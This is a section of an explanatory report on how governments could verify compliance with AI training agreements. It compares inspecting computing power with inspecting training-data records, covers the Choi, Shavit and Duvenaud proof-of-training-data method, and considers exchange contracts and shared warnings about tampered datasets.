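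### Data records and computing power as evidence

Governments that agreed to limit AI training, or to keep certain knowledge out of models, would want to check that the others were complying. Most proposals for doing so rely on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Few companies make these chips, and running them takes large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Data records have different strengths and weaknesses as a way to check compliance.

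| | Computing power | Training-data records |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspector could examine | Chips, buildings and electricity use | Files that the developer hands over |
| What it would reveal | Roughly how much training took place | What the model learned from, and whether the developer filtered it |
| How a developer could cheat | Rent chips in another country | Leave a dataset out of the records |
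| What the developer would have to expose | The size and timing of its training | Much of the recipe for its model |

Computing power is harder to hide than data, but evidence from Shanghai suggests that inspectors who counted chips only in China would miss much of the training by leading Chinese developers. Graylin reports that these developers still train largely on advanced foreign chips, which they access through partners outside China. A limit on computing power also would not identify models with hazardous knowledge, since a small model trained on dangerous biology data could pose a greater risk than a far larger one trained without it.

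Researchers have proposed ways to make data records harder to falsify. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggested ways for a developer to convince an inspector that a particular model was trained on particular data. One method relies on the tendency of a model to fit data unusually well for a short time after training on it, which an inspector can detect in copies of the model saved during training. The inspector needs those copies and the data, and developers that will not name the websites they crawl are unlikely to hand over either.

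One advantage of exchange records over a developer's own files is that another organisation creates them. If a developer claimed never to have trained on the virus reports, a dated contract on an exchange would at least show that it had bought them. But the developer could have obtained them privately, so the lack of a contract would not prove the claim. The exchanges are also state-owned, so an American inspector would have to trust a body controlled by the government under inspection. No government or exchange appears to have proposed using the records in an agreement.

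Exchanging warnings about tampered datasets would require less trust. An exchange could publish the name and fingerprint of a corrupted file, and developers anywhere could check whether they held a copy without revealing what other data they had used. This is also only an idea. It would work best for open datasets, which many developers in both countries download, but those datasets do not need an exchange.
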